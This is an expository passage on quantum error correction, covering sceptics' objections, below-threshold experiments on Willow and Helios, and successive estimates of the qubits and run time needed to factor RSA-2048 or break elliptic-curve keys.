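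New versions of the objection still appear. *Remark on internal relaxation in large number qubit systems* (Janßen, 2026) argues that a large set of coupled qubits acts as its own environment. It estimates that coherence is at risk once the number of qubits is well above ln(τ/T), where τ is the time scale of the coupling between two parts of the machine and T is the period of one qubit. If τ is a million times T, ln(τ/T) is only about 14. But the paper does not analyse error correction. It also treats the couplings as a general source of relaxation, whereas a quantum computer switches most of them on deliberately, in a known sequence that further gates could reverse.

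### Levin's distant decimals

The computer scientist Leonid Levin doubted quantum mechanics itself, at least in the regime a large quantum computer would need. In *The Tale of One-Way Functions* (2003), he objected that the theory would have to hold to hundreds of decimal places, when nobody had seen a physical law hold to more than about a dozen. With 1,000 qubits in an equal superposition, for example, each amplitude is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. He also doubted that neutrinos, gravitational waves and other disturbances that cannot be shielded would produce only the kinds of error that codes can correct.

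Levin compared Shor's algorithm to an earlier result by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, who showed that factoring takes few arithmetic operations if each operation counts as one step, however long the numbers are. The numbers quickly become astronomically long, so cryptographers rejected that way of counting and went on using RSA. Levin thought reliance on exponentially small amplitudes should be rejected too.

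Aaronson replied in *Multilinear Formulas and Skepticism of Quantum Computing* that a thousand coin flips produce a sequence with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and nobody considers that number unphysical. Amplitudes, like probabilities, evolve linearly, so there is no obvious reason for small ones to be more fragile. The hundreds of decimal places are mostly leading zeros, and it is the relative error that matters. If every amplitude is wrong by 1% of its own size, the whole state is wrong by about 1%, and no measurement will differ much from the prediction.

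Levin also argued that a failed quantum computer would teach physicists nothing. The number of distinguishable states grows so fast with the number of qubits that recognising a typical one would take a machine larger than the universe. Aaronson answered that physicists could refute quantum mechanics by showing that the state was far from the predicted one, without identifying it. The states in a quantum algorithm are also far from typical, because a fairly short list of gates produces them. In principle, an experimenter could run the gates backwards and check whether the qubits return to their starting state.

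### Who has to prove what

Aaronson thought the critics' main weakness was that they never said where quantum mechanics would stop working. He challenged them to name a property that separates the states physicists have already made from those needed to factor large numbers. Tiny amplitudes don't separate them, since 10,000 photons polarised at 45° have amplitudes of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. Entanglement among many particles doesn't either, because cat states have it. Applying a Hadamard gate to each qubit of a cat state produces both properties at once.

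His own candidate, which he did not believe in, was that nature might allow only "tree states", which a formula with a modest number of additions and products can describe. He then proved that some states used in error correction need formulas whose size grows faster than any power of the number of qubits. Experiments with large enough codes could therefore test the idea.

One sceptic, the computer scientist Oded Goldreich, did not accept the challenge. Aaronson reports that Goldreich expected the states in Shor's algorithm to take exponential time to prepare, but saw no obligation to define the property that would make them hard to prepare.

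The burden of proof seems to depend on the claim. Anyone who says that large quantum computers are impossible in principle is predicting either that quantum mechanics fails or that noise violates the theorems' assumptions, and should say which. Showing that a particular machine will work requires measuring its noise, because no threshold theorem shows that real qubits meet its conditions.

The mathematician Gil Kalai accepts quantum mechanics but conjectures that noise in entangled systems is correlated. In his view, two strongly entangled qubits tend to suffer errors together, and errors in a highly entangled system synchronise, giving a substantial chance that many qubits fail at once. Since error correction depends on highly entangled states, such noise would make it fail however good the individual qubits were. Staudt classes Kalai's objections as more speculative than the results about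 particular noise models. His conjectures are about nature and do not imply any mistake in the theorems.

Kalai debated his conjectures with the physicist Aram Harrow in 2012, in a series of posts on the blog *Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP*. Harrow objected that noise comes from the way qubits interact with their surroundings, and that ordinary quantum mechanics gives no reason for it to depend on how entangled they are. He also asked Kalai why the same pessimism would not rule out reliable classical computers, which are made of quantum parts too. That year Harrow and Steven Flammia published two counterexamples to one of Kalai's formal conjectures, though these did not settle how real devices behave.

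Kalai later put more weight on a prediction about hardware, arguing that small noisy quantum devices have too little computing power to produce the high-quality codes that larger machines would need, so engineers will never get error rates low enough. Aaronson has become more optimistic. In November 2025 he wrote on his blog that, given how fast the hardware was improving, a fault-tolerant quantum computer might run Shor's algorithm before the next US presidential election, in 2028.

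## Experiments below the threshold

Kalai's prediction that hardware will never be good enough can be tested without a large computer. Experimenters store a logical qubit in a small code, then in a larger one on the same hardware, and compare how often each fails. If the hardware's error rate is above the threshold, the larger code fails more often. Google ran this test in 2024 on a superconducting chip called Willow, and the larger code failed less often. In October 2026 Quantinuum reported a much wider margin on Helios, its trapped-ion machine.

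### The surface code and Λ

The surface code grew out of Kitaev's codes of 1996. It arranges d² data qubits in a square grid, with d² − 1 measure qubits between them as ancillas. Each measure qubit checks the data qubits next to it, four in the middle of the grid and two at the edges. Half of the checks compare bits and half compare signs. A distance-7 code uses 97 qubits, and its checks only need gates between neighboring qubits.

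If a data qubit in the middle of the grid suffers a bit flip, the two bit checks that include it both fail. If a second qubit in one of those checks also flips, that check passes again and the next one along fails instead. A chain of errors therefore makes checks fail only at its two ends. A decoder, a program on an ordinary computer, works out from the failed checks which errors probably occurred. Preskill (2026), in *Quantum error correction gets real*, notes that this is easy when errors are rare, because the chains are short. Measurements can be wrong too, so the machine repeats the checks for about d rounds, and the decoder looks for patterns across time as well as across the grid.

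A chain that runs from one edge of the grid to the opposite edge makes no check fail, but it changes the encoded data. The shortest such chain has d errors, so the code has distance d, and (d + 1)/2 errors along that path are enough to mislead the decoder. The logical error rate per round is roughly

ε_d = C (p/p_th)^((d + 1)/2),

where p is the physical error rate, p_th is the threshold and C is a constant. When d rises by two, it takes one more error to cause a failure, and the logical error rate falls by the suppression factor

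Λ = ε_d / ε_(d+2) ≈ p_th/p.

If Λ is above 1, larger codes are more reliable and the hardware is below the threshold. The larger Λ is, the fewer physical qubits are needed to reach a given error rate. Starting from a distance-7 code with an error rate of 10⁻³, reaching 10⁻¹² takes about 30 steps if Λ is 2. Each step adds 2 to the distance, so the final code has a distance of 67 and needs nearly 9,000 physical qubits. If Λ is 10, nine steps are enough, and the code needs about 1,250 qubits.

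Measuring Λ also doesn't require agreement on where the threshold lies. Simulations in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) put it between 0.5% and 1.14% per gate, depending on the assumptions. Λ is measured on the real device, so it reflects all of the device's noise, including correlated noise.

### Willow

*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI, 2024) tested a quantum memory, which only has to preserve a logical qubit. The team prepared a known logical state on a 105-qubit chip, ran up to 250 rounds of checks, and measured the data qubits to see whether the decoder recovered the original state. The distance-7 code used 101 qubits, including four that helped remove leakage, in which a qubit leaves the two levels used to store information. The team compared it with nine distance-3 codes and four distance-5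 codes on different parts of the same chip, so that one unusually good or bad patch would not distort the result.

The logical error rate more than halved at each step, with Λ = 2.14 ± 0.02, and reached 0.143% per round at distance 7. The logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit in it.

The team also injected extra errors to find the threshold directly. Larger codes did better when fewer than about 20% of the checks detected an error, and worse above that level. Below the threshold, the logical error rate fell less steeply than the formula predicts, with an exponent about 80% of the ideal value. Google suspected that correlated errors were the cause.

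Threshold theorems also assume that physical error rates stay constant as the machine grows. On Willow, the share of checks that detected an error rose from 7.7% at distance 3 to 8.5% at distance 5 and 8.7% at distance 7. Google attributed the rise to edge effects and stray coupling between qubits, and expected it to level off in larger processors.

Decoding also has to keep up with the hardware. A round on Willow takes 1.1 microseconds, and a decoder that falls behind accumulates a backlog. Google's most accurate decoder needed 24 microseconds per round, so it could only analyse the data afterwards. On a second, 72-qubit chip, the team ran a distance-5 code with a faster decoder, which returned its answer an average of 63 microseconds after the last round. That delay stayed about the same for runs of up to a million rounds, so no backlog built up. The faster decoder was somewhat less accurate,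 and Λ fell from about 2.2 to 2.0.

### Bursts of errors

Willow's surface codes fail too often to reveal rare problems. Google looked for them with repetition codes, which need few qubits to reach a large distance. The team ran a distance-29 code on the 72-qubit chip for 2 × 10¹⁰ rounds, about five and a half hours of processor time.

Up to a distance of about 15, the error rate fell exponentially, with Λ around 8.4. Beyond that it levelled off at about 10⁻¹⁰ per round, many orders of magnitude above what the formula predicts for the longest codes. Six bursts, roughly one an hour, caused this. Each raised the error rate in a neighbourhood of about 30 qubits for several hundred rounds.

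Google could not explain the bursts at the time. *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array* (Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) traced them to radiation striking the chip. The impact breaks up some of the paired electrons that carry current in a superconductor. On earlier chips, the resulting particles crossed the junctions inside the qubits and drained the qubits' energy. Willow's junctions have a barrier that mostly prevents this, but particles near a junction still lower the qubit's frequency, by up to 3 megahertz, for about a millisecond. A shift of 1 megahertz is enough to turn a qubit's phase through a full circle in one round.

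The group recorded 101 bursts in two hours, far more than one an hour, so most bursts are probably too small to cause a logical error in a long code. Cosmic rays are only part of the cause. *Synchronous Detection of Cosmic Rays and Correlated Errors in Superconducting Qubit Arrays* (2024) compared 266.5 hours of errors in a ten-qubit array with signals from cosmic-ray detectors, and attributed about 17% of the correlated events to cosmic rays.

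These bursts are the kind of noise that the threshold theorems exclude. On Willow, the assumption of weak correlation is good enough for error rates down to about 10⁻¹⁰ and fails below that. But this floor depends on the chip's design. Google's previous processors suffered an impact about every ten seconds and had a floor near 10⁻⁶, which the new junctions helped lower by a factor of 10,000. The bursts give little support to Kalai's conjecture that entanglement itself causes correlated noise, because Kurilovich and colleagues saw the same phase errors in nearby qubits that were not part of any code.

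### Helios

Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, repeated the test on Helios, which holds 98 barium ions and can move them so that any two can interact. They used color codes, which place qubits at the corners of hexagonal tiles and check both the bits and the signs of each tile. The smallest is Steane's seven-qubit code. A computer can perform every Clifford gate transversally on any of these color codes.

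The memory test consisted of 20 rounds of checks followed by a measurement. The logical qubit failed in 178 of 15,840 runs at distance 3, 17 of 21,600 at distance 5, and 3 of 29,000 at distance 7. These results give a Λ of about 12.

| | Willow (2024) | Helios (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits used at distance 7 | 101 | 73 |
| Logical error rate per round at distance 7 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
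| Λ for memory | 2.14 ± 0.02 | 12 (10 to 15) |
| Λ for logical gates | not tested | about 9 |
| Time per round | 1.1 microseconds | several milliseconds |

With only three failures at distance 7, the error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 9 × 10⁻⁶. Λ also depends on the decoder. The value of 12 comes from a decoder that is generally too slow to use during a computation. Two neural networks that were fast enough gave 7 and 8. Another fast decoder gave 11, though the team tested it only on recorded data.

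Much of the improvement came from dealing with leakage, which Plenio and Knight had warned about in 1996. Each qubit in Helios can leak into six other levels of its ion. Lasers now push leaked ions back during the computation, and the circuit regularly swaps data qubits with freshly reset ones. Compared with swapping alone, using both methods reduced the logical error rate fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5.

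The data also seem to support the theorem's assumptions. The share of checks that detected an error was about the same at all three distances, and errors were correlated only within a round or between neighbouring rounds. But the distance-7 test covered fewer than 600,000 rounds, so it would almost certainly have missed an event as rare as Willow's hourly bursts, which occurred about once in three billion rounds. Helios is so slow that running as many rounds as Google's repetition-code test would take years.

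### From memory to computation

A quantum computer must also run gates on its logical qubits. Lavasani and colleagues ran random sequences of up to 209 two-qubit Clifford gates, ending with one that should undo the others, and counted how often the qubits failed to return to their starting state. Without encoding, the error rate was 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ per gate. Distance-3 codes reduced it only slightly, to 7 × 10⁻⁴, but distance-5 codes reduced it to 7 × 10⁻⁵. The threshold behaviour therefore holds for these gates as well as for memory, although the estimate of Λ is much less certain for the gates.

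A month earlier, *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues, 2026) had tested a more compact code on Helios. The code stores two logical qubits in 20 physical ones, plus ancillas. With error correction running between gates, the error rate was 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ per two-qubit Clifford gate, compared with 1.2 × 10⁻³ for unencoded qubits.

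Gates on superconducting surface codes are much further behind. Because distant qubits cannot interact directly, the computer has to perform gates by merging, splitting and reshaping neighbouring patches of the grid. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor*, built a full set of Clifford gates this way on a 107-qubit chip in China. Their logical controlled-NOT had an average fidelity (how close the result is to the intended one) of only 64%, partly because preparing and measuring some of the test states added errors. All their gates used distance-3 patches, so the experiment does not show whether larger codes would do better.

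Neutral atoms, which lasers can hold and move, are a third option. In *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer*, Bluvstein, Geim and colleagues (2025) found that a distance-5 surface code had 2.14 times fewer errors per round than a distance-3 code in a four-round test. About half of the errors came from lost atoms, and the error pattern showed no sign of large correlated events. The group also demonstrated T gates, which rotate a qubit's phase by 45 degrees and, like Shor's Toffoli gate, complete a universal gate set.

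Researchers have begun to run whole programs on encoded qubits. *Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms* (2026) describes small versions of an optimisation algorithm and an algorithm for linear equations, both run in Steane's code on Helios and an older Quantinuum machine. The largest run so far came in November 2026. According to Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, IBM and the University of Chicago used 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit gates and 468 T gates for a calculation beyond the practical reach of classical computers. Encoding reduced the error rate to about a tenth of the physical rate. This figure compares encoded with unencoded hardware, whereas Λ compares two sizes of code, so the figure does not show how much a larger code would help.

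### Hagar's missing costs

Amit Hagar, a philosopher of science at Indiana University, thinks these experiments show less than they seem to. In *The Threshold Theorem in Watts* (2026), he argues that nobody has measured how the resources needed for fault tolerance increase as machines grow. He does not claim that fault tolerance will fail.

His first complaint is that companies measure Λ at distances 3 to 7 and then assume it stays the same out to 25 or 30. Google, for example, projected that a distance-27 code with 1,457 qubits would reach an error rate of about 10⁻⁶. Getting there from distance 7 takes ten more steps, and if Λ averaged 1.8 instead of 2.14 over those steps, the error rate would be more than five times higher.

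Google's repetition codes partly test this kind of extrapolation. At distance 15, halving the share of checks that detected an error reduced the logical error rate about 250-fold, close to the 2⁸ = 256 that the formula predicts. So the formula held well beyond distance 7, until the bursts became the main source of logical errors. However, repetition codes are simpler than surface codes and correct only one kind of error.

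Hagar also argues that the original theorem assumes hardware that never drifts out of calibration, decodes errors instantly, has all the cold, fresh ancillas it needs, and uses no power to suppress noise before error correction begins. He notes that a surface code on one IBM-style layout of superconducting qubits needed up to 484 extra control pulses per round to protect idle qubits. He also cites an estimate of 6.25 watts per physical qubit, based mostly on existing refrigerators. At that rate, a machine with 20 million qubits would use 125 megawatts.

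Hagar fairly describes what the theorem leaves out, but this does not show that the theorem's favourable scaling is wrong. The theorem bounds the number of qubits and operations. If each qubit and operation uses a fixed amount of power, the total power grows as slowly as that number does. Hagar's objection is serious only if the power used by each one rises as the machine grows.

Calibration is his best candidate. The settings of neighbouring qubits affect one another, so the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with chip size. Yet he cites calibration times for Google's software of about 3.6 seconds per qubit, rising to 1.4 hours for 1,057 qubits, which is only a little worse than proportional growth. Results at that size rely on simulation, however.

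Drift is a problem even on a small chip. Hagar cites measurements on hardware from a company other than Google, in which the logical error rate of a distance-3 code more than doubled after a single two-qubit gate was left uncalibrated for eight hours. He concedes that Google's 72-qubit Willow chip did much better. Across 16 runs over 15 hours, its Λ stayed at 2.18 ± 0.07. The team recalibrated three times, but the runs just after a recalibration were no better than those just before. Hagar calls this the strongest published evidence for the optimists, but points out that it covers one small processor for less than a day.

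Recalibrating currently means stopping the computation, which would not work for an algorithm that runs for days. *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a possible alternative. The checks already reveal when errors become more frequent, so a learning program can use them to adjust more than a thousand control settings. When the researchers deliberately made some settings drift, the program and a matching adjustment to the decoder kept the logical error rate 3.5 times steadier. In simulations, the program learned equally fast for larger codes. So far it has worked only across many short runs, and in a long computation its trial adjustments would add some errors. Hagar replies that the power the program uses should also be counted.

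Hagar proposes to test his objection by measuring how much extra power it takes to cut the logical error rate tenfold, including the power for cooling, control, decoding and time lost to recalibration. He wants to compare successive generations of hardware, because a refrigerator draws about the same power whatever code is running, and a single measurement would therefore prove little. He says he will accept that his objection was wrong if the extra power stays flat over two generations while the number of qubits grows tenfold.

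## How many qubits it takes to factor a large number

The threshold theorems show that the overhead of reliable quantum computing grows only polylogarithmically with the length of the computation, but they don't determine how large that overhead is. A machine for breaking RSA could need a million qubits or 10²⁰ without contradicting them. For a particular computation, researchers make a resource estimate. They choose an algorithm, an error-correcting code and a physical error rate, then calculate how many qubits the machine would need and how long it would run.

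### Preskill's million qubits

In 1997 Preskill estimated what it would take to factor a 130-digit number, a task that then kept the best classical computers busy for a few months. Such a number has about K = 430 bits. The circuit he chose uses 5K encoded qubits and 38K³ Toffoli gates, which comes to 2,150 qubits and 3 × 10⁹ gates. A computation of that size will probably succeed if each encoded gate fails less than once in 10⁹ operations and each waiting qubit less than once in 10¹² steps. If physical error rates are 10⁻⁶, three levels of Steane's seven-qubit code meet both targets. Each encoded qubit then takes 7³ = 343 physical ones, so the data fills

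2,150 × 343 ≈ 740,000 qubits,

and ancillas bring the total to about a million.

Today's physical qubits still have error rates 100 to 1,000 times higher than Preskill assumed, and those rates are at or above the threshold of his scheme. Most later estimates use the surface code, which works at an error rate of 0.1% but needs more physical qubits for each logical qubit.

### Factories for special states

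A surface-code computer can perform Clifford gates directly, but each of the billions of Toffoli gates in factoring uses up special states, called magic states, prepared in advance as in Shor's 1996 scheme. A part of the machine called a factory makes these states.

A freshly made magic state is too noisy to use, so the factory combines several, checks the result and discards it if a check fails. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) uses factories that turn eight states, each with an error probability p of 10⁻⁷, into one with an error probability of 28p², or about 3 × 10⁻¹³. If a computation used 6.5 billion of these, the chance that at least one was bad would be about 0.2%.

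The faster the computer has to run, the more qubits its factories need. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, consider a machine that uses half a million magic states per second. Making each state occupies the equivalent of 50,000 qubits for one round of checks. A round takes about 1 microsecond on superconducting hardware, so the factories occupy 25,000 qubits. Neutral atoms and trapped ions need 100 microseconds or more per round, so the same output would take at least 2.5 million qubits.

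### Counting one machine

Gidney, who works at Google, estimated the resources needed to factor a 2,048-bit number, the size of a common RSA key. He assumed a square grid of qubits that interact only with their neighbours, an error rate of 0.1% per gate, 1 microsecond per round of checks, and 10 microseconds for the control system to react to a measurement.

The algorithm keeps 1,280 logical qubits of input, most of them idle at any moment, and does its arithmetic on another 131. The layout adds 126 patches of surface code for six factories and some workspace. That makes 1,537 logical qubits, which Gidney rounded up to 1,600. One run takes about 12 hours, or 4.3 × 10¹⁰ rounds, so the code has to protect

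1,600 × 4.3 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 6.9 × 10¹³ qubit-rounds.

If each logical qubit fails with probability 10⁻¹⁵ per round, about 93% of runs finish without a logical error. That is good enough, because the computer can repeat a failed run.

Gidney projects that a surface code of distance 25 reaches this error rate. A patch of distance d uses 2(d + 1)² physical qubits, including the gaps between patches, so a distance-25 patch uses 1,352. Gidney packs idle logical qubits more tightly by protecting groups of smaller patches with an additional outer code. This arrangement, called a yoked surface code, uses 430 physical qubits per logical qubit.

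| Part of the machine | Logical qubits | Physical qubits for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle input | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Arithmetic | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Factories and workspace | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |
| Whole machine | 1,537 | | 897,864 |

He reported this as "less than a million" to leave some slack. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, later counted 36 more temporary qubits in the same design and arrived at 980,000.

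The factories largely determine the run time. Each finishes a state every 150 rounds, so six of them supply one every 25 microseconds. The whole factorization needs about nine runs and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, which would take 1.9 days at that rate. Clearing intermediate results and repeating failed runs bring Gidney's total to about five days.

These numbers depend heavily on the hardware. With a threshold near 1%, an error rate of 0.1% should give a suppression factor Λ of about 10. Babbush and colleagues describe that error rate as consistent with a scaled-up version of Google's existing processors, but Willow's measured Λ was 2.14. If Λ stayed at 2.14, getting from Willow's distance-7 result to a logical error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would take a distance-81 code, with more than 13,000 physical qubits per patch, about ten times as many as Gidney allows.

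The target of 10⁻¹⁵ is also far below the lowest error rate that Google's repetition codes reached, about 10⁻¹⁰. Bursts of correlated errors, about one an hour, kept the rate from falling further. If bursts were as frequent per qubit as on Google's 72-qubit chip, Gidney's machine would suffer about 150,000 of them in a single run. A distance-25 patch might survive a burst because it is much larger than the area a burst affects, but no one has built such a patch yet. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, adds that the estimate assumes a chip with no defective qubits.

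### From hundreds of millions to one million

In 2012 Austin Fowler and three colleagues published an influential plan for a large surface-code computer that included an estimate of what factoring would require. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) compared their design with that estimate and several others by multiplying the number of qubits by the run time. Their machine would use 20 million qubits for eight hours, or about 7 million qubit-days, and they estimated that the earlier designs would need roughly a hundred times as many. To finish in one day, a machine with that requirement would need about 700 million qubits.

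That is far more than Preskill's million qubits, but the number to factor is almost five times as long and the assumed error rate is a thousand times higher.

Gidney's 2025 estimate kept the hardware assumptions of the 2019 estimate, so the fall from 20 million qubits to under one million came entirely from better methods and a longer run time. The biggest change was in the arithmetic. Factoring a number N involves multiplying many numbers modulo N, and the running product seemed to need a register as long as N. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher designed a circuit that avoids this. It calculates only the product's remainder on division by a small prime, adds that prime's contribution to a short running total, clears the workspace and moves on to the next prime. Sharma and Lau illustrate the principle with the product 99, which leaves a remainder of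 8 on division by 13 and 14 on division by 17. No other number below 221 leaves both remainders. Gidney uses thousands of 21-bit primes. His running total needs only 33 qubits because the leading digits of the answer are enough to find the period.

The first version of this method needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates. Gidney reduced that to 6.5 billion. This is still more than twice the 2019 count, but the algorithm uses about 1,400 logical qubits, compared with about 6,200 in 2019.

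The rest of the reduction came from better codes and more efficient ways to make magic states. Yoked surface codes store idle logical qubits using about a third as many physical qubits. Cultivation, which grows a magic state inside a small code and discards it as soon as an error is detected, replaced the first stage of the old factories. Each factory shrank from 120 patches to 12.

Undoing each of these improvements in Gidney's layout shows roughly how many qubits it saves. The old factories would add about 0.9 million qubits, ordinary storage 1.2 million, and the old arithmetic at least 2 million. Undoing all three together would bring the machine to over 9 million, because the old arithmetic has many more qubits to store. The 2019 design also ran more factories at once to finish faster, which probably explains much of the remaining gap to 20 million.

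### The estimates of 2026

Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to cut the qubit count by another factor of ten without changing the physical assumptions, and so far he has been right. Sharma and Lau, whose research workflow relied on AI agents, kept his hardware model and let several primes share each table lookup. Their design for a budget of one million qubits uses 997,192 and takes 2.66 days, while Gidney's takes 3.10 days on the same timing model. With 3.2 million qubits, the computation could finish in 16 hours.

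The much smaller machines proposed in 2026 all assume different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) keeps the error rate of 0.1% but replaces the surface code with quantum low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which fit more logical qubits into the same number of physical ones. The machine then needs under 100,000 qubits to finish in a month, or 139,000 to finish in a week. Babbush and colleagues object that each qubit would need connections to ten others, some far away, and that these codes still lack efficient decoders. They consider a flat grid of half a million qubits a more realistic engineering goal for their own problem.

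*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) lowers the estimate to 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits designed to make bit flips very rare, so the code only has to correct phase flips. The estimate assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years between bit flips. If the interval were an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. Most of the saving comes from the hardware, since even simple repetition codes would need only 49,649 cat qubits.

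A still smaller figure appears in the title of *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026). But small machines can be very slow. Sharma and Lau give reference times of 25 and 110 years for factoring a 2,048-bit number on two compact processors from that paper.

Shor's 1994 work also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much of the web and uses much shorter keys than RSA for similar strength. Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, found that breaking a 256-bit key would take either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. If each gate takes 15 microseconds, the first version would run in 23 minutes and the second in 18. They estimate that the machine would need fewer than half a million physical qubits, compared with about 9 million in the best earlier design.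 IonQ, a company that builds trapped-ion computers, claims that 20,000 qubits could break such a key in under 26 days.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Run time | Assumed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preskill, 1997 | 430-bit number | About 1 million | Not given | 10⁻⁶ |
| Fowler and colleagues, 2012 | RSA-2048 | About 700 million, inferred from the 2019 comparison | If one day | About 10⁻³ |
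| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 10⁻³ |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | 10⁻³ |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | 1 month | 10⁻³ |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 5 × 10⁻⁴ for phase flips, no bit flips |
| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | RSA-2048 | 997,192 | 2.66 days | 10⁻³ |
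| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic-curve key | Under 500,000 | 18 or 23 minutes | 10⁻³ |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | 256-bit elliptic-curve key | At most 30,000 | 1 hour | 5 × 10⁻⁴ for phase flips, no bit flips |

Proofs now support some of the logical counts. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) uses the proof-checking language Lean to formalize a count of about 6,190 logical qubits and 2.7 billion Toffoli gates for RSA-2048. Babbush and colleagues kept their circuits secret to avoid helping attackers, but published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify a claim without learning the details behind it. The proof shows that they have a circuit of the stated size for the step that needs the most resources, and that the circuit passed a test on 9,000 random inputs. Neither proof covers the conversion to physical qubits, which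 still depends on assumptions about hardware.

### What a finite number is good for

A threshold theorem gives an investor or a government little to act on, because it would still be true if the machine needed more qubits than anyone could ever make. With an estimate of a million qubits, they can compare that number with Willow's 105 and see where improvements would help most. In Gidney's layout, idle storage uses 61% of the qubits and the factories only 11%, so denser storage would save far more qubits than smaller factories. Engineers can also use estimates to compare designs, such as a large, simple chip and a small one with connections that are hard to build.

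An estimate gives people who have to replace vulnerable encryption an upper bound on the size of machine needed to break it, if its assumptions hold. A better method could always lower that bound. Babbush and colleagues warn that overestimating the requirements creates a false sense of safety and encourages people to wait. Gidney supports a draft plan by the US standards agency NIST to deprecate vulnerable systems after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. He does not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he doesn't want security to depend on progress being slow.

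There are reasons for urgency besides qubit counts. On 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys based on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, reports that Google did not explain why it had singled out P-256 and cited only a call for urgency from the US National Security Agency. A day earlier, the agency had warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use.

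## Whether the theorem, the algorithm or the hardware made quantum computing credible

Counting the qubits needed to break RSA makes sense only if a large quantum computer could work. In early 1994 quantum computing was barely respectable. The committee choosing papers for that year's STOC, one of the two main conferences in theoretical computer science, included Shor and rejected the paper by Daniel Simon that led him to his own algorithm. He told the historian Zierler (2025), in *Peter Shor on the genesis of Shor's algorithm*, that the committee did not want another of "these crazy quantum computing papers". Yet Caves, in *Quantum Information Science*, calls the subject "definitely a field by 2000".

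Different participants credit Shor's algorithm, the proofs about error correction or the first quantum gates. They disagree partly about whether to explain the interest in quantum computing or its credibility. A technology can attract attention and money before anyone expects it to work. It becomes credible when people who know the physics accept that someone could, in principle, build it.

The paper counts below come from *Bibliometric Analysis in the Field of Quantum Technology* (Scheidsteger, Haunschild and colleagues, 2021), which is based on a search of the Web of Science, a database of journals and conference proceedings.

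| Year | Main events | Papers on quantum computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | April: Shor's algorithm. May: Landauer objects at Santa Fe. August: NIST workshop. December: Wineland hires Christopher Monroe to build quantum components | 24 |
| 1995 | Ignacio Cirac and Peter Zoller publish a design for an ion-trap computer. May: Shor submits the nine-qubit code. December: two groups publish quantum gates | 63 |
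| 1996 | May: Shor's fault-tolerant scheme. August: Haroche and Raimond's attack. October and November: threshold theorems. December: Santa Barbara panel | 99 |
| 1997 | *Science* publishes a method of quantum computing by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | 144 |
| 1998 | *Science* publishes Knill, Laflamme and Zurek's threshold result | 257 |
| 1999 | *Reviews of Modern Physics* prints its first article with "quantum information" in the title or abstract | 274 |
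| 2000 | Monroe leaves NIST to start an ion-trap group at the University of Michigan | 423 |

### A year with an algorithm and no codes

For 13 months after April 1994, there was a quantum factoring algorithm but no published way to correct quantum errors. That period shows how credible the algorithm could make quantum computing without error-correcting codes.

News of Shor's factoring algorithm spread quickly. Shor gave a talk at Bell Labs one Tuesday on a related problem, the discrete logarithm. By the weekend Vazirani had heard a garbled report that Shor could factor numbers, and by then Shor had worked out how to do so. Charles Clark, a physicist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), organised a workshop in Gaithersburg, Maryland, that August. According to NIST, Clark remembers it as the first major workshop in the field, with people from universities, industry,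 national laboratories and the intelligence community. More meetings followed in Turin, Texas and Santa Fe before the end of the year.

None of this required much confidence that a quantum computer could be built. Shor told Zierler that for the first few years "everybody was completely convinced that it was not doable". "Everybody" is probably an exaggeration, but it is striking that he remembers so little optimism when he had the most to gain from it.

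Shor thought computer scientists cared because the algorithm threatened the extended Church–Turing thesis. This is the claim that a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, can do in polynomial time anything that any other computer can do in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows only as a power of the input's length). Cryptographers cared because they might have to replace the protocols that protect the internet. Both groups could take an interest before knowing whether a large quantum computer was possible, but they eventually needed to know. If noise ruined every such machine, the thesis would survive and RSA would be safe from Shor's algorithm.

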